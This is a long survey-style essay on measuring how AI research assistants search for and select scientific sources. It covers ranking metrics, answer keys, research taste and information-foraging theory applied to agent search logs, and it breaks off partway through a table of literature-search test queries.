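# Measuring how well AI research assistants choose their sources

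## What is being measured, and how search is scored

AI research assistants are programs, built on large language models, that find, read and summarise scientific work. Some also propose and run experiments. Many requests specify what the assistant should look for, such as a paper with a certain property or the source of a certain claim, but others give it only a problem. The assistant must then decide where to look, what to keep and when to stop. Information-foraging judgment is the ability to make these decisions well. The name comes from a theory that compares people looking for information with animals looking for food. To measure this judgment, researchers give an assistant a problem, record what it finds and compare the result with an answer key. How much the comparison means depends on how the request is worded, how the score is calculated and where the key came from.

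### An open brief and what it leaves open

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, summarise the goal of a real machine-learning project: to build an environment in which search agents learn, by reinforcement learning, to answer scientific questions from biomedical papers. Take out reinforcement learning, which gives away the method, and the goal becomes an open brief, a request that states a problem but names no paper, method, dataset or person to find. It might read like this:

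> We want an AI agent that answers scientific questions by searching biomedical papers and reasoning over them. We have no training questions, document collection or benchmark. Find us ten papers to read, one dataset to start from and one person to consult.

These lines don't specify what a good paper would be. The assistant could treat the project as a training problem and look for ways to teach a model to search by rewarding right answers, or treat it as a retrieval problem and read about how search engines handle medical vocabulary. That guess shapes its queries, which determine the papers it sees. If papers on general web search turn up, it has to judge whether their techniques would work in biomedicine. And since the list has only ten places, it must at some point decide whether a fourth paper on one technique is more useful than a first paper on another.

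The dataset needs different checks, because a large collection of biomedical questions can look ideal in its description and still be too easy. Trehan and Chopra report that the trained agent in the project behind this brief scored 57.2% on questions that had not been paraphrased and 44.9% on paraphrased ones, which it could not answer by matching keywords. An assistant that never looks at how the questions are worded could recommend the wrong dataset. Choosing a person to consult also takes care, since the most cited author in the field may know less about the present obstacle than the doctoral student who assembled the last such dataset. The standard tools in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for scientific agents, let an agent look up authors by name and list their papers. A publication list shows what someone has worked on, which is only part of what one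 wants from an adviser.

The model searches in a loop: it writes a query, reads the titles and abstracts that a search engine returns, and picks its next step. *PaperScout* (Pan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with two tools, one that sends a query to a search engine and one that fetches the papers a given paper cites. Each paper that comes back gets a relevance score between 0 and 1, and those above a threshold join a pool. The pool soon becomes too large for the model to read at once, so the agent sees a summary of it, along with its own past queries. The summary divides the best papers into those whose references the agent has already followed and those whose references it hasn't. The agent then decides whether to search again, follow another reference list or do neither.

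Opening a paper takes more effort than glancing at its abstract, and *AgentHop* (2026), a test of question answering across linked papers, reflects this with a points limit. The agent starts with 30 points and uses one for each navigation step and five for each section it reads, so it can read at most six sections. It has to rely on cues that take few points to obtain when choosing what to read, and submit when it judges that it has enough information. Outsiders can only partly follow these choices. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026) points out that the model itself determines which findings influence its later searches, so it is hard to tell why it discarded a particular paper or stopped when it did.

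### Supplied and self-formed criteria

Pan and colleagues give an example of a quite different request, for papers that apply reinforcement learning to protein folding but avoid Transformers, the network design behind most language models. Here the user has supplied a criterion for what makes a source correct. The search may still take a long time, and some conditions can only be checked in the full text, but the criterion is enough to judge whether a paper should be returned. *ScholarQuest* (2026) can therefore leave the checking to a model, with instructions to give full marks only to papers that meet every core requirement of the query. Writing such instructions for the biomedical brief would first require deciding what the project needs, which is most of the task.

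*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a literature-search test built from open briefs, expresses the difference formally. One brief may lead to two solutions, z₁ and z₂, that rest on different sets of earlier papers, Y(z₁) and Y(z₂). The assistant isn't told which solution researchers will reach, so it searches using its own provisional criterion, which can change as it reads. For example, an assistant that starts by looking at retrieval might find an abstract about rewarding a model when its answer exactly matches the reference. Papers it had passed over on generating short factual questions would then look useful, because a program can check the answers to such questions.

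Ding and colleagues distinguish requests that supply a criterion from open briefs by what information the agent has, and they treat this as separate from difficulty. A request that supplies a criterion can be the harder of the two. A high score on such requests is therefore weak evidence about open briefs, however hard the requests were, because the assistant never had to work out the criterion itself.

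### Relevance, credibility and usefulness

A "good" source can mean one that is relevant to the topic, credible, or useful for the next step of the work. Because these properties often occur together, evaluators may be tempted to measure only relevance and assume the other two.

After a journal retracts an article, its title and abstract still match the same queries, so a relevant search result may not be trustworthy. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models, running offline, whether each of 161 retracted articles that had drawn unusual public attention had been retracted. The models answered no for 82%, 84% and 88% of the articles, often citing the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract. All the retractions predated the models' training cutoffs by at least nine months. The result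 covers only what models can identify without web access. An assistant with web access could look up an article's status, but it would still have to initiate the check.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to one minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted work without a warning. Retractions are so rare that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 however it chose its sources, so the score is informative only on contested or fraud-prone questions. Retraction is also only the crudest sign of unreliability. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) argues more generally that a document can contribute to an answer without being a reliable basis for it, and that a publisher's expertise should match the subject of the question.

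A paper can also be relevant to a project without being useful to it. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 researchers who had led 207 recent computer-science projects to go through candidate papers and mark those whose ideas had advanced the project or could have done so. The papers they rejected were all on topic, because either the finished article cited them or a search system had ranked them highly. The rejected papers were at least as close to the research question as the marked ones, both in shared words and on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Nearly half of the marked papers (49.5%) came from outside the project's subject area. Researchers often marked a paper because a limitation in it had prompted them to try something else.

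### Exposure, selection and ranking

An assistant can miss a useful paper at several points between the brief and the final list. Exposure, the first stage of search, concerns whether the paper appears in the results the assistant sees. Selection concerns whether the assistant keeps a useful paper it has seen, and ranking concerns how it orders the papers it keeps. Ding and colleagues score all three from the log of a single search.

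The oldest measures are based only on the list of sources the assistant returns. Precision is the share of returned sources that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct sources that the assistant returns. Raising one tends to lower the other. On 50 real queries with human-annotated answers, Pan and colleagues' agent had a precision of 0.442 and a recall of 0.574 when it kept only papers with a relevance score of at least 0.5. Its recall was 0.691 when every paper it had ranked was counted. The first hundred results of an ordinary Google search had a precision of 0.059 and a recall of 0.304.

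Unlike the two measures above, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) accounts for the fact that some correct papers matter more than others and that a reader starts at the top of the list. Each correct paper has a gain, a number for how valuable it is, and every other paper has a gain of zero. nDCG multiplies each gain by a discount, 1/log₂(rank + 1), that shrinks further down the list. It then adds up the products and divides the sum by the total for the best possible list, which gives a score between 0 and 1. nDCG@10 counts only the first ten places.

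Take a brief with three useful papers, of gains 3, 2 and 1. All three appear in the search results. The assistant submits an irrelevant paper first, then the gain-3 paper, then the gain-1 paper, and leaves out the gain-2 paper. It has returned two of the three correct papers, so recall is 2/3. Precision happens to be 2/3 as well, since two of the three papers it returned are correct. The stage scores take a little more arithmetic:

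| Rank | Discount | Best list from all papers seen | Best order of the papers kept | List as submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/log₂(2) = 1.000 | 3 × 1.000 = 3.000 | 3 × 1.000 = 3.000 | 0 × 1.000 = 0.000 |
| 2 | 1/log₂(3) = 0.631 | 2 × 0.631 = 1.262 | 1 × 0.631 = 0.631 | 3 × 0.631 = 1.893 |
| 3 | 1/log₂(4) = 0.500 | 1 × 0.500 = 0.500 | 0 × 0.500 = 0.000 | 1 × 0.500 = 0.500 |
| Sum | | 4.762 | 3.631 | 2.393 |
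| Sum ÷ 4.762 | | **1.00** (exposed) | **0.76** (selected) | **0.50** (final nDCG) |

The exposed score is the highest score possible with the papers the search found, and here it is 1. Leaving out the gain-2 paper lowers the score by 0.24, and putting an irrelevant paper on top lowers it by another 0.26. Moving that paper to the bottom would raise nDCG from 0.50 to 0.76 but leave precision and recall at 2/3. If the search had found only the gain-1 paper, the score could not have exceeded 1/4.762, or 0.21, however well the assistant chose and ordered its sources.

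Whoever builds the test chooses the gains. Ding and colleagues use 7, 3 and 1 for the three grades of papers that supply ideas, and lower values for papers that supply tools or data. With 7, 3 and 1 in the example above, the selected score becomes 0.81 and the final score 0.52, so the same behaviour looks like a smaller fault of selection and a larger one of ranking. nDCG does not penalise irrelevant papers at the end of a list, so an assistant can pad its answer to ten papers without lowering its score. Such padding does lower precision, which therefore helps measure how well the assistant judges when to stop.

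A loss at one stage shows where value was lost, but not why. If a useful paper never appeared, the assistant may have misread the problem or worded its queries badly, or the search engine may have returned poor results. Ding and colleagues say that distinguishing these explanations requires an intervention, such as changing one of these factors and running the search again.

### Where the answer key comes from

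All of these scores require knowing which papers are useful. That information usually comes from expert labels, later citations or a model acting as judge.

Using expert labels assumes that experts can recognise a useful source and, when looking back on their own work, correctly remember what helped. The labels also depend on what the experts are asked. In *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), human assessors first note whether an abstract contains information on the topic and then grade how valuable it is, giving the top grade to papers they would definitely read when writing a related-work section. That standard suits a literature review, but a paper can belong in a related-work section without helping with the next experiment. Kim and colleagues asked about the progress of the project itself, which is closer to what matters for an open brief. Hindsight may bias their labels, and even collaborators disagree.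 In a preliminary check on a single paper, coauthors recovered 43 to 60% of the first author's choices, though they marked only about seven papers per question. The first author had also chosen 84 to 88% of the papers they marked.

A key made from later citations rests on the assumption that the papers a finished article cites helped and that the rest did not. Such keys take little effort to make, and can be rebuilt as new articles appear. But they record only one route to a solution, so an assistant that finds the groundwork for a different, equally good solution scores zero. Kim and colleagues' labels give some idea of the error. When researchers considered their question from the perspective of a particular subfield, 43.6% of the papers they credited were absent from their own bibliography, compared with only 4.5% for the project's central question. Even so, a paper's presence in the bibliography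 is weak evidence that it influenced the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the full article and its reference list, identified on average 32.2% of the papers that the researchers credited for the central question.

Using a model as a judge assumes that it will apply the criterion the test's makers intended. This is often reasonable when the model is given the criterion. *AstaBench* has a model grade its paper-finding test against a rubric, while a program scores its biomedical search test. When the information need is vague, model judges accept more documents as relevant. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) compared four model judges on two test collections. Given only a short title for each need, they called 70.67% of the documents relevant in one collection and 63.44% in the other. A fuller description of the need lowered the share. An open brief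 deliberately gives little such description, so a model grading answers to it must use its own criterion, and its mistakes may resemble those of the assistant it grades.

In practice, a benchmark can combine different kinds of answer key. Ding and colleagues start from later citations and have three models grade how much each cited paper mattered. Pan and colleagues add a model's relevance score to their counts because they expect the human annotations to be incomplete.

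### Research taste

Choosing sources is close to what researchers call taste. The *Research Taste* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-safety researchers write, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". The usual working definition is slightly tighter: judging, before the outcome is known, which problems, methods and experiments are worth pursuing.

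Authors differ on whether taste includes choosing what to read. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, put reading first in their definition, ahead of problems and methods, and their test scores both the literature a proposal cites and its idea. Kim and colleagues likewise call deciding which existing idea to build on a critical part of taste. Others leave reading out. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, uses "taste" to mean judging which experiments are worth running, and Trehan and Chopra test the choice of a project's next direction. For Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, taste is the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They paid their human experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting the task, which treats reading as preparation for exercising taste. The models they tested had internet access, so what a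 model read could affect its result but was not scored separately.

The narrower definition treats taste and reading as separate abilities, so researchers can test whether good readers also tend to have good taste. If taste includes reading, a finding that they do is partly built into the definition.

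## Information-foraging theory and the measures it suggests

Recall and nDCG don't account for the resources a search uses. An assistant that finds three useful papers in ten tool calls gets the same score as one that needs two hundred calls to find the same three. Information-foraging theory does account for resources, because its measure of a search is how much valuable information it yields per unit of resources used.

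Information foraging theory adapts optimal foraging theory from ecology, which explains an animal's feeding habits by working out which habits would bring in the most energy for the time spent. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) replaced energy with information. It compared ordinary document search to a wolf hunting its prey, and a filter that waits for new documents to a spider's web. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) divided the theory into a diet model (which items to take), a patch model (how long to stay in one place) and a model of information scent (how to guess an item's value from the outside). *Thirty-two years of research on information foraging theory* (Nwagwu, 2024) counted 449 papers on the subject up to 2023.

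In a 2007 book on the theory, Pirolli argues that people search for information with mental mechanisms that first evolved for finding food. Bryant (2014) summarises this argument for military intelligence analysts in *Information foraging theory*. Language models did not evolve this way, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to forage well. The theory works better as a standard for AI assistants. It gives the best possible result under stated assumptions, so an evaluator can measure how far a search falls short.

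### Which papers to open

Suppose an assistant comes across several types of paper as it searches. Each type has a value g, a handling time h (the minutes it takes to read one) and an encounter rate λ (how many turn up per minute of searching). In one minute of searching, the assistant meets λ papers of a given type. Reading them takes another λh minutes and brings in λg units of value. Adding up over the types it chooses to read gives the overall rate of gain:

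R = Σλg / (1 + Σλh)

The 1 in the denominator is the minute of searching. A forager can find the best diet by ranking the types by profitability, which is g divided by h. It starts with the most profitable type and adds the next one only if its profitability is at least as high as the rate R that the better types already give.

If strong papers are worth 10 units, take 10 minutes each to read and turn up once in every 20 minutes of searching, reading only these gives R = 0.5/1.5, or 0.33 units a minute. Weak papers worth 2 units that also take 10 minutes have a profitability of 0.2, which is less than 0.33, so the assistant should skip them. If weak papers turned up every five minutes and the assistant read them all, R would drop to 0.26, because it would have less time to search for strong ones. If strong papers turned up only every 100 minutes, reading them alone would give R = 0.1/1.1,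 or 0.09. The weak papers would then be worth reading, because including them would raise R to 0.16.

Whether a weak paper is worth opening depends on how easily the searcher can find something better, not on how common weak papers are. Pirolli and Card use junk mail as an everyday example. If it isn't worth reading, receiving more of it doesn't change that. An evaluator therefore can't give a middling paper a fixed "worth opening" label, since the right label depends on what else the search tools can find. A good assistant should also become choosier when it gets a better search engine.

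### When to leave a patch

Useful sources tend to cluster in places called patches, such as a database, a page of search results or one paper's reference list. Pirolli and Card studied Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorts a large document collection into about ten clusters and shows a short summary of each, and they treated each cluster as a patch. A user who opened a cluster saw its titles in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a steady rate and there was no natural point to stop before the end. If the titles were sorted by relevance, the user would find most of the good ones early and fewer and fewer afterwards, as with search engine results.

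The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) gives the best time to leave a patch when returns diminish in this way. The searcher should leave when the current rate of gain in the patch falls to the long-term average across all patches, counting travel time between them.

For example, suppose every patch yields 10(1 − e^(−t/10)) units after t minutes, and reaching a new one takes 5 minutes. The current rate of gain is e^(−t/10), which starts at 1 unit a minute and falls. The long-term average is 10(1 − e^(−t/10))/(t + 5). The two are equal, at 0.42 units a minute, after about 8.6 minutes, when the searcher has taken 58% of what the patch holds. Staying for 20 minutes would collect 86% of it but lower the average to 0.35. Leaving after 3 minutes would lower the average to 0.32. If a new patch is only 1 minute away, the best time to leave is after about 4.2 minutes, with 34% of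 the value collected and an average of 0.66.

An AI agent can usually send a new query in seconds, so information-foraging theory implies that it should often leave a page of results that still holds useful papers. If the agent then moves on to better results, an evaluator who counts every paper left behind as a mistake would penalise good behaviour.

### Information scent and its tests on people

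Both models assume that the searcher can estimate value before paying for it. Information scent is the set of cues, such as a title, an abstract or the text of a link, from which a searcher makes that estimate. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, a computer model of how people browse the web, calculate the scent of a link L for a goal G as follows:

Scent(G, L) = Σᵢ (Bᵢ + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ)

Here i runs over the words of the goal and j over the words of the link. S is the strength of association between two words. The researchers estimated it from how often the words occur near each other in large text collections. W is the attention each link word receives, and B reflects how common a goal word is in general. In their example, someone looking for "medical treatments for cancer" sees a link with the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". The link shares no words with the goal but has a strong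 scent because these words tend to appear in the same texts.

An earlier paper, *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997), compared simple versions of this idea with people's choices. It used logs of eight people looking for relevant documents among 742,833 with Scatter/Gather. At each of 151 points where someone chose a cluster, a program ranked the available clusters by scent and recorded the rank of the one the person picked. Pirolli tested three measures of scent: shared words, similarity between the contexts in which words occur, and a calculation like the one above. All three matched people's choices better than chance (p < 0.0005). The results for shared words differed most from chance, although 56% of the clusters had no word in common with the task, so this measure could not rank those clusters against each other.

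Pirolli also looked for the choosiness that the diet model predicts. Over 533 choices, the strongest scent that people passed up rose with the average scent of everything on the screen. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the rejected clusters are part of that average, so the two numbers would rise together even if people chose at random. He reports only the outcome of a separate analysis, in which a rough diet model predicted the number of clusters people selected to within about 25%.

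Fu and Pirolli first tested their model on eight web users from an earlier study, *Information Scent as a Driver of Web Behavior Graphs*. For that study, Card, Pirolli and colleagues (2001) had recorded the users in detail, including their eye movements and what they said aloud as they worked. Scent predicted the users' choice of links better than position on the page did, but position mattered too. The second version of the model therefore simulates a user who reads links one at a time and clicks when one seems good enough, or goes back when the page has been disappointing. This version fitted the behaviour of 74 further users better than either the first version or position alone.

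In both studies, the participants had a fixed task. Fu and Pirolli drop B from their formula because the goal stays the same throughout. The evidence that people follow scent therefore comes from searches in which the task supplied something close to a criterion.

### What to measure in an agent's log

An agent's log lists its queries, the results it saw, the items it opened and what each step cost. With a value for each source, an evaluator can turn each model into a measure:

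| Part of the theory | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | Value per call | Total value of the useful sources found, divided by the number of tool calls (or tokens, or minutes) |
| Diet | Wrongly opened | Sources the agent opened whose value per unit of reading cost was below the best achievable rate |
| Diet | Wrongly skipped | Sources the agent saw but did not open whose value per unit of reading cost was above that rate |
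| Patch | Overstaying | Calls in a patch after its current rate of gain fell below the average |
| Patch | Early stopping | Value that further calls would have found at an above-average rate |
| Scent | Accuracy of estimates | Agreement between the agent's estimate before opening a source and the source's value |

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls and finds sources worth 12 units, or 0.3 units per call. It uses ten of those calls on the bottom half of one list of results and finds sources worth only 1 unit. The other 30 calls yield 11 units, or about 0.37 per call. At that rate, ten calls elsewhere would have yielded about 3.7 units, so the agent lost about 2.7 units by staying on the list too long.

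If the evaluator uses the agent's own average rate as the threshold, poor searching hides poor selection. An agent that searches badly has a low average, which makes almost any paper look worth opening and almost any patch worth staying in. The best rate that any agent has achieved on the same brief with the same tools is a safer threshold.

Skipped sources also need values, because a key that covers only what the agent opened can reveal wasted reading but not missed opportunities. Early stopping is even harder to assess, because the log ends where the agent stopped. The evaluator has to continue the search from that point, for instance by reading the next twenty results or letting another agent carry on. Even then, finding a good paper at position 60 after forty useless ones doesn't prove that stopping was a mistake, since the agent couldn't have known it was there. Similarly, opening a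 paper with a misleading abstract is a reasonable decision that turns out badly, and the evaluator can distinguish it from poor judgment only by checking the estimate the agent made before opening the paper.

In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) used language models to label each step of human search sessions with a foraging concept, such as "following scent", "poor scent" or "leaving patch". The labels agreed with those of human experts 92.4% of the time on 500 sessions, but the researchers had tuned their prompts on the same sessions. When they used the labels to predict behaviour on film ratings, the prediction score improved by up to 6.6% over behavioural data alone, but by only 1.8% over randomly shuffled labels. The labels barely helped on web searches. They seem to add little to the record of the steps themselves, which is a reason to prefer measures built on value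 and cost.

### Rewarding an agent for what it gathers

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used the theory to train an agent, InForage, by reinforcement learning. Most such training rewards only a correct final answer. Qian and Liu's reward has three parts:

Reward = β^max(0, T−2) × (answer score + α × coverage)

Coverage is the share of the documents needed for the answer that the agent found at any point in its search. T is the number of steps, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, an agent that finds every document in five steps earns 0.73 × 1.5, or 1.09, if it answers correctly and 0.36 if it answers wrongly. A reward for answers alone would give nothing for the wrong answer. Including coverage in the reward therefore makes it possible to distinguish a bad search from a bad conclusion during training.

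The factor β penalizes extra steps. In this example, each step past the second multiplies the whole reward by 0.9, so another search is worthwhile only if it raises the expected total by more than 11%. This resembles Charnov's rule, except that the designer sets the threshold in advance instead of the agent learning it from how rich its surroundings are.

To train the agent, Qian and Liu needed searches with known good sources. Annotators recorded 500 by hand, moving from page to page and noting which ones contributed, and GPT-4o then generated 20,000 similar ones. InForage, using a small model with 3 billion parameters, answered 41.0% of questions correctly on average across eight sets, against 35.6% for the best other method. On 500 of the new multi-step questions it scored 44.1%, against 36.7% for the best alternative, though it had trained on 19,500 questions of the same kind. Removing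 the reward for coverage lowered its scores on every set. Removing the penalty for long searches lowered them on every set except the new questions, each of which combined at least four pieces of evidence. Qian and Liu suggest that such tasks may need longer searches. If so, one fixed penalty per step can't suit both simple and complex briefs, and a score of value per call will favour short searches on briefs that need long ones.

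### Deciding when to stop

Stopping too late can also hurt a language model's reasoning, because irrelevant text fills its working context. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a training method called DeepControl. After each search, a controller scores the new evidence by a weighted average of its novelty and how much it helps with the question. If the score stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the controller prompts the agent to stop. If the agent tries to stop while recent scores are high and its confidence in the correct answer is still low, the controller prompts it to search once more. These prompts become rarer as training goes on, and the finished agent works without them.

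The method also separates seeing a source from opening it. The agent first gets only the title and first sentence of each passage and must decide whether to ask for the rest, which is the decision the diet model describes. On seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained in this way averaged 41.1%. It averaged 38.0% without the control over stopping, 36.4% without the control over opening, and 30.3% without either. So both decisions mattered, and what to open mattered slightly more. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues report a gain of 9.4 points over an earlier method, Search-R1, but the gain was 4.7 points over the stronger of the two Search-R1 versions they list.

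In the main version of the method, the controller decides whether to force another search by checking how confident the agent is in the correct answer. This is possible when training on factual questions, but for an open brief nobody has a correct answer to check against. Xiong and colleagues also describe variants of this check that do not need the correct answer. Those variants and the stopping rule based on low scores would carry over to open briefs more easily, provided that something could judge whether new evidence helps.

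*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler way to compare such rules. It describes any search as a series of two actions. To "select" is to read the next unread document in a list the agent already has, and to "spawn" is to make a new list, usually with a new query, and read its first document. Each action earns a reward for what the document contained. The score for the search is Σ w(t)r(t), where r(t) is the reward at step t and w(t) is a weight the evaluator chooses. With the logarithmic discount from the previous section as the weight, the score is the sum used to calculate nDCG. If every step up to a limit has weight 1 and later steps have weight 0, it counts the useful documents found within a budget. Unlike ordinary nDCG, the score uses the order in which the agent read the documents, including the useless ones,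 rather than the order of its final list.

Huo and colleagues compared four strategies, each with four search engines, on a standard collection of web queries. GPT-4o-mini judged the documents and GPT-5 wrote new queries. In the simplest strategy, the agent reads down a single list of results. In another, it writes a batch of alternative queries at the start and works through the resulting lists, returning first to whichever has just produced something relevant. In the other two, it moves on to a new query after five irrelevant documents. One of these limits the number of new queries, and the agent goes back to the old lists once it reaches the limit.

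In one test, each search ended after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row (20, 30 or 50). The batch strategy found the most relevant documents with every search engine and every limit, but it also read more. When one list stopped yielding relevant documents, a relevant document from another could reset the count and prolong the search. Because strategies can read different amounts under the same stopping rule, a fair comparison has to plot the number of relevant documents each one found against the number it read. By that measure, reading down a single list was the least efficient strategy. GPT-4o-mini's judgments both steered these searches and determined which documents counted as relevant, so the test can't show whether those judgments were good. In a separate test that used human judgments and a fixed budget, both the strategy and the search engine made a clear difference.

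### Deciding when to switch

Of the systems described here, *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) applies the patch model most directly. Its agent is meant to collect pages on a theem from all over the web, for example to find every American university with a support programme for autistic students. A patch is the pages that a query returns plus everything within a few links of them. With ten results, eight links per page and a depth of three, a patch contains up to 5,850 pages, more than half of the 10,000-page budget in the paper's tests, so the agent can't exhaust its patches and has to decide when to leave.

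A language model estimates the chance that each unvisited link leads to a relevant page, which serves as the scent. West and Dragut compared rules that look back at the share of relevant pages so far in the patch with rules that look ahead to the average scent of the ten best links. The agent leaves when this number falls below a threshold, which is either fixed or an average over earlier patches. They tested the rules on four themes for which a list of the institutions to be found already existed:

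| When the agent leaves a patch | Universities (1,928) | Fortune 500 job pages (500) | Law schools (197) | Autism programmes (133) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| After 50 pages | 16.1% | 18.4% | 72.6% | 30.8% |
| Past yield below a fixed threshold | 14.8% | 23.8% | 85.3% | **39.1%** |
| Past yield below the average of earlier patches | 2.4% | 17.0% | 72.6% | 31.6% |
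| Past yield below a recent average | 4.4% | 19.8% | 70.6% | 26.3% |
| Scent below the average of earlier patches | **20.3%** | 20.6% | 79.2% | 33.1% |
| Scent below a recent average | 15.5% | **24.6%** | **86.8%** | 35.3% |

The percentages are the shares of listed institutions that the agent found. Most of the improvement came from leaving at all, which a simple limit of 50 pages achieves. The best rule for each theme added another 4 to 14 percentage points. Timing still mattered, since an agent that switched at random found only 25.4% of the law schools.

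The rules based on past yield did badly on universities, and the marginal value theorem suggests one reason. Under the theorem, a searcher decides when to leave a patch by comparing the current rate of gain with the overall average. These rules replace the current rate with the average yield since the agent entered the patch, which falls more slowly. In the earlier example with 5 minutes of travel, a searcher who made this substitution would leave after 20.6 minutes instead of 8.6. Scent is an estimate of what the next pages will yield, so it is closer to the current rate that the theorem requires.

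A second reason is that West and Dragut counted each relevant page as gain, and any page on a university's site was relevant. One run visited 2,457 pages in a patch around the University of Chicago's website. Of these, 2,399 were relevant, but they covered only 28 web domains. The agent was doing very well by its own measure. If it had counted new institutions instead, it would have found about one per 88 pages and had good reason to leave the patch.

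On autism programmes, the thresholds based on earlier patches failed in another way. Many patches contained nothing relevant, so the average fell towards zero and the agent stayed in patches where it was finding nothing. The same problem arises when an evaluator judges an agent against its own poor average. The fixed threshold avoided it, but West and Dragut had chosen that threshold separately for each theme after trial runs, and an agent with a new brief would not have that advantage.

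They also tested commercial research assistants, which had no page limit and stopped when they had written a report. Claude's and Gemini's deep-research modes found 91.9% and 93.4% of the law schools, more than any version of PatchScout, because one accreditation body lists them all. They found 1.1% and 1.8% of the universities. An assistant that recognises a complete list doesn't need to forage, so checking for one is a sensible first step on any brief.

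### The value of a source under an open brief

All the calculations so far start from g, the value of a source, which is unknown when the brief is open. Pirolli and Card wrote that a document has value only in relation to a larger task, and that the searcher usually needs more information even to define the goal of that task. To get numbers, though, they set value equal to the number of relevant documents collected. The AI studies also substitute something measurable for value. InForage learned from lists of the right pages, DeepControl from correct answers, and PatchScout from a description of what belongs in the collection.

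A searcher who doesn't know a source's value can use its expected value, but this leaves out how a source can help the searcher choose what to read next. Suppose an assistant has an hour, each paper takes ten minutes to read, and two approaches to the problem are equally likely to be right. Papers on the right approach are worth 10 units each and papers on the wrong one are worth nothing, but reading them doesn't reveal which approach is right. Six papers on either approach have an expected value of 30 units. A survey paper that settles the question is worth only 1 unit in itself, so the diet model ranks it last, at 0.1 units a minute against an expected 0.5 for the others. But reading the survey and then five papers on the right approach yields 51 units.

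The theory can accommodate this. In the same 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card worked backwards from a deadline to find the best sequence of actions in Scatter/Gather. Early in a search, it was best to keep regrouping clusters, which yields no documents, and to collect documents later, once the clusters were richer. The survey's benefit also comes later. But to score an agent on such choices, an evaluator must know how much each source changes the value of the others, and evaluators rarely know this for a real research project, even after it ends.

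A partial solution is to have the agent record an estimate of each source's value before opening it, then score the search once with those estimates and once with the answer key. An agent that follows its own estimates efficiently but scores badly against the key has formed the wrong criterion. An agent that works through poor papers while leaving highly rated ones unopened may have a sound criterion but forages badly. The two faults need different remedies, and value per call alone would not distinguish them.

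### Patches without boundaries, and farming

The patch model also assumes that moving between patches takes time and that the searcher doesn't come back. But an agent can keep ten lists of results open and return to any of them with no extra time or effort. As travel time approaches zero, so does the best length of stay, and the agent's task becomes choosing the list most likely to have a good next item. Huo and colleagues' batch strategy works this way. Such agents can still overstay in a list, but overstaying should be judged against the best item available in any other open list.

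Chatbots blur the boundaries further. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour, 2024) uses a thought experiment to compare learning about mutual funds from web pages with asking ChatGPT. On the web, each page is a patch, and the reader can see from the other results what else is available. A chat is a single patch that grows with every question. The user gets one answer and no sign of the alternatives, so they can't tell what they are giving up by accepting it. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour think people still weigh value against effort, for instance when they skim the start of a reply and decide to rephrase the question, but they present their account as hypotheses to test. An assistant that gets its information from another model's summary, and never sees the list of results, would be in the same position. Its log would include its questions but not the sources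 it passed over, so the measures of wrongly skipped sources could not be calculated.

Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, go further and argue that people will increasingly cultivate information instead of foraging for it, much as early societies moved from gathering food to growing it. Their example is a researcher writing an article on the laws of information retrieval. In the past, the researcher had to run many queries, visit articles and follow citations. Now the researcher can "plant" a prompt, "grow" the answer with further prompts, "weed" out invented citations and "fertilise" the result by adding a paper. They expect this to yield more for less effort, since people don't have to move from one patch of information to another.

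The prediction may well be right about how people spend their time, but the machine then does much of the foraging. Azzopardi and Roegiest's farmers use systems that retrieve documents, and the paper that serves as fertiliser must first be found. Someone who weeds out an invented citation must also check it against the literature. When a brief asks for papers to read and a person to consult, the assistant has to find ones that exist. Datasets are a partial exception. For the biomedical project in the previous section, a model could write training questions from published abstracts, so the assistant can compare the effort of making a dataset with that of finding one. The diet model can treat the new dataset as one more item, with its own value and handling time, but a test that scores only retrieved sources would give the assistant no credit for choosing it.

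## Literature-search tests that state what counts as relevant

If a query states what counts as relevant, an evaluator can tell which sources qualify and write the answer key before an agent starts searching. LitSearch (2024), an early test of this kind, measured how well systems retrieve and rerank papers. Newer tests give an agent search tools and let it take many steps.

### Queries and answer keys

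*ScholarQuest* has 1,111 queries about computer science, of four kinds. A method query asks for papers that use a certain technique, and a setting query for papers on a certain task, dataset or field of application. A comparison query asks for papers which report that one thing outperforms another. A scope query sets an explicit boundary, often by excluding something. The table gives a real query of each kind, with the average recall for all queries of that kind when only the first 100 results count:

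| Kind | Example | Correct papers | Recall, one-shot search | Recall, PaperScout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | "Which papers explore the use of deep reinforcement learning for video summarization?" | 11 | 0.303 | 0.408 |
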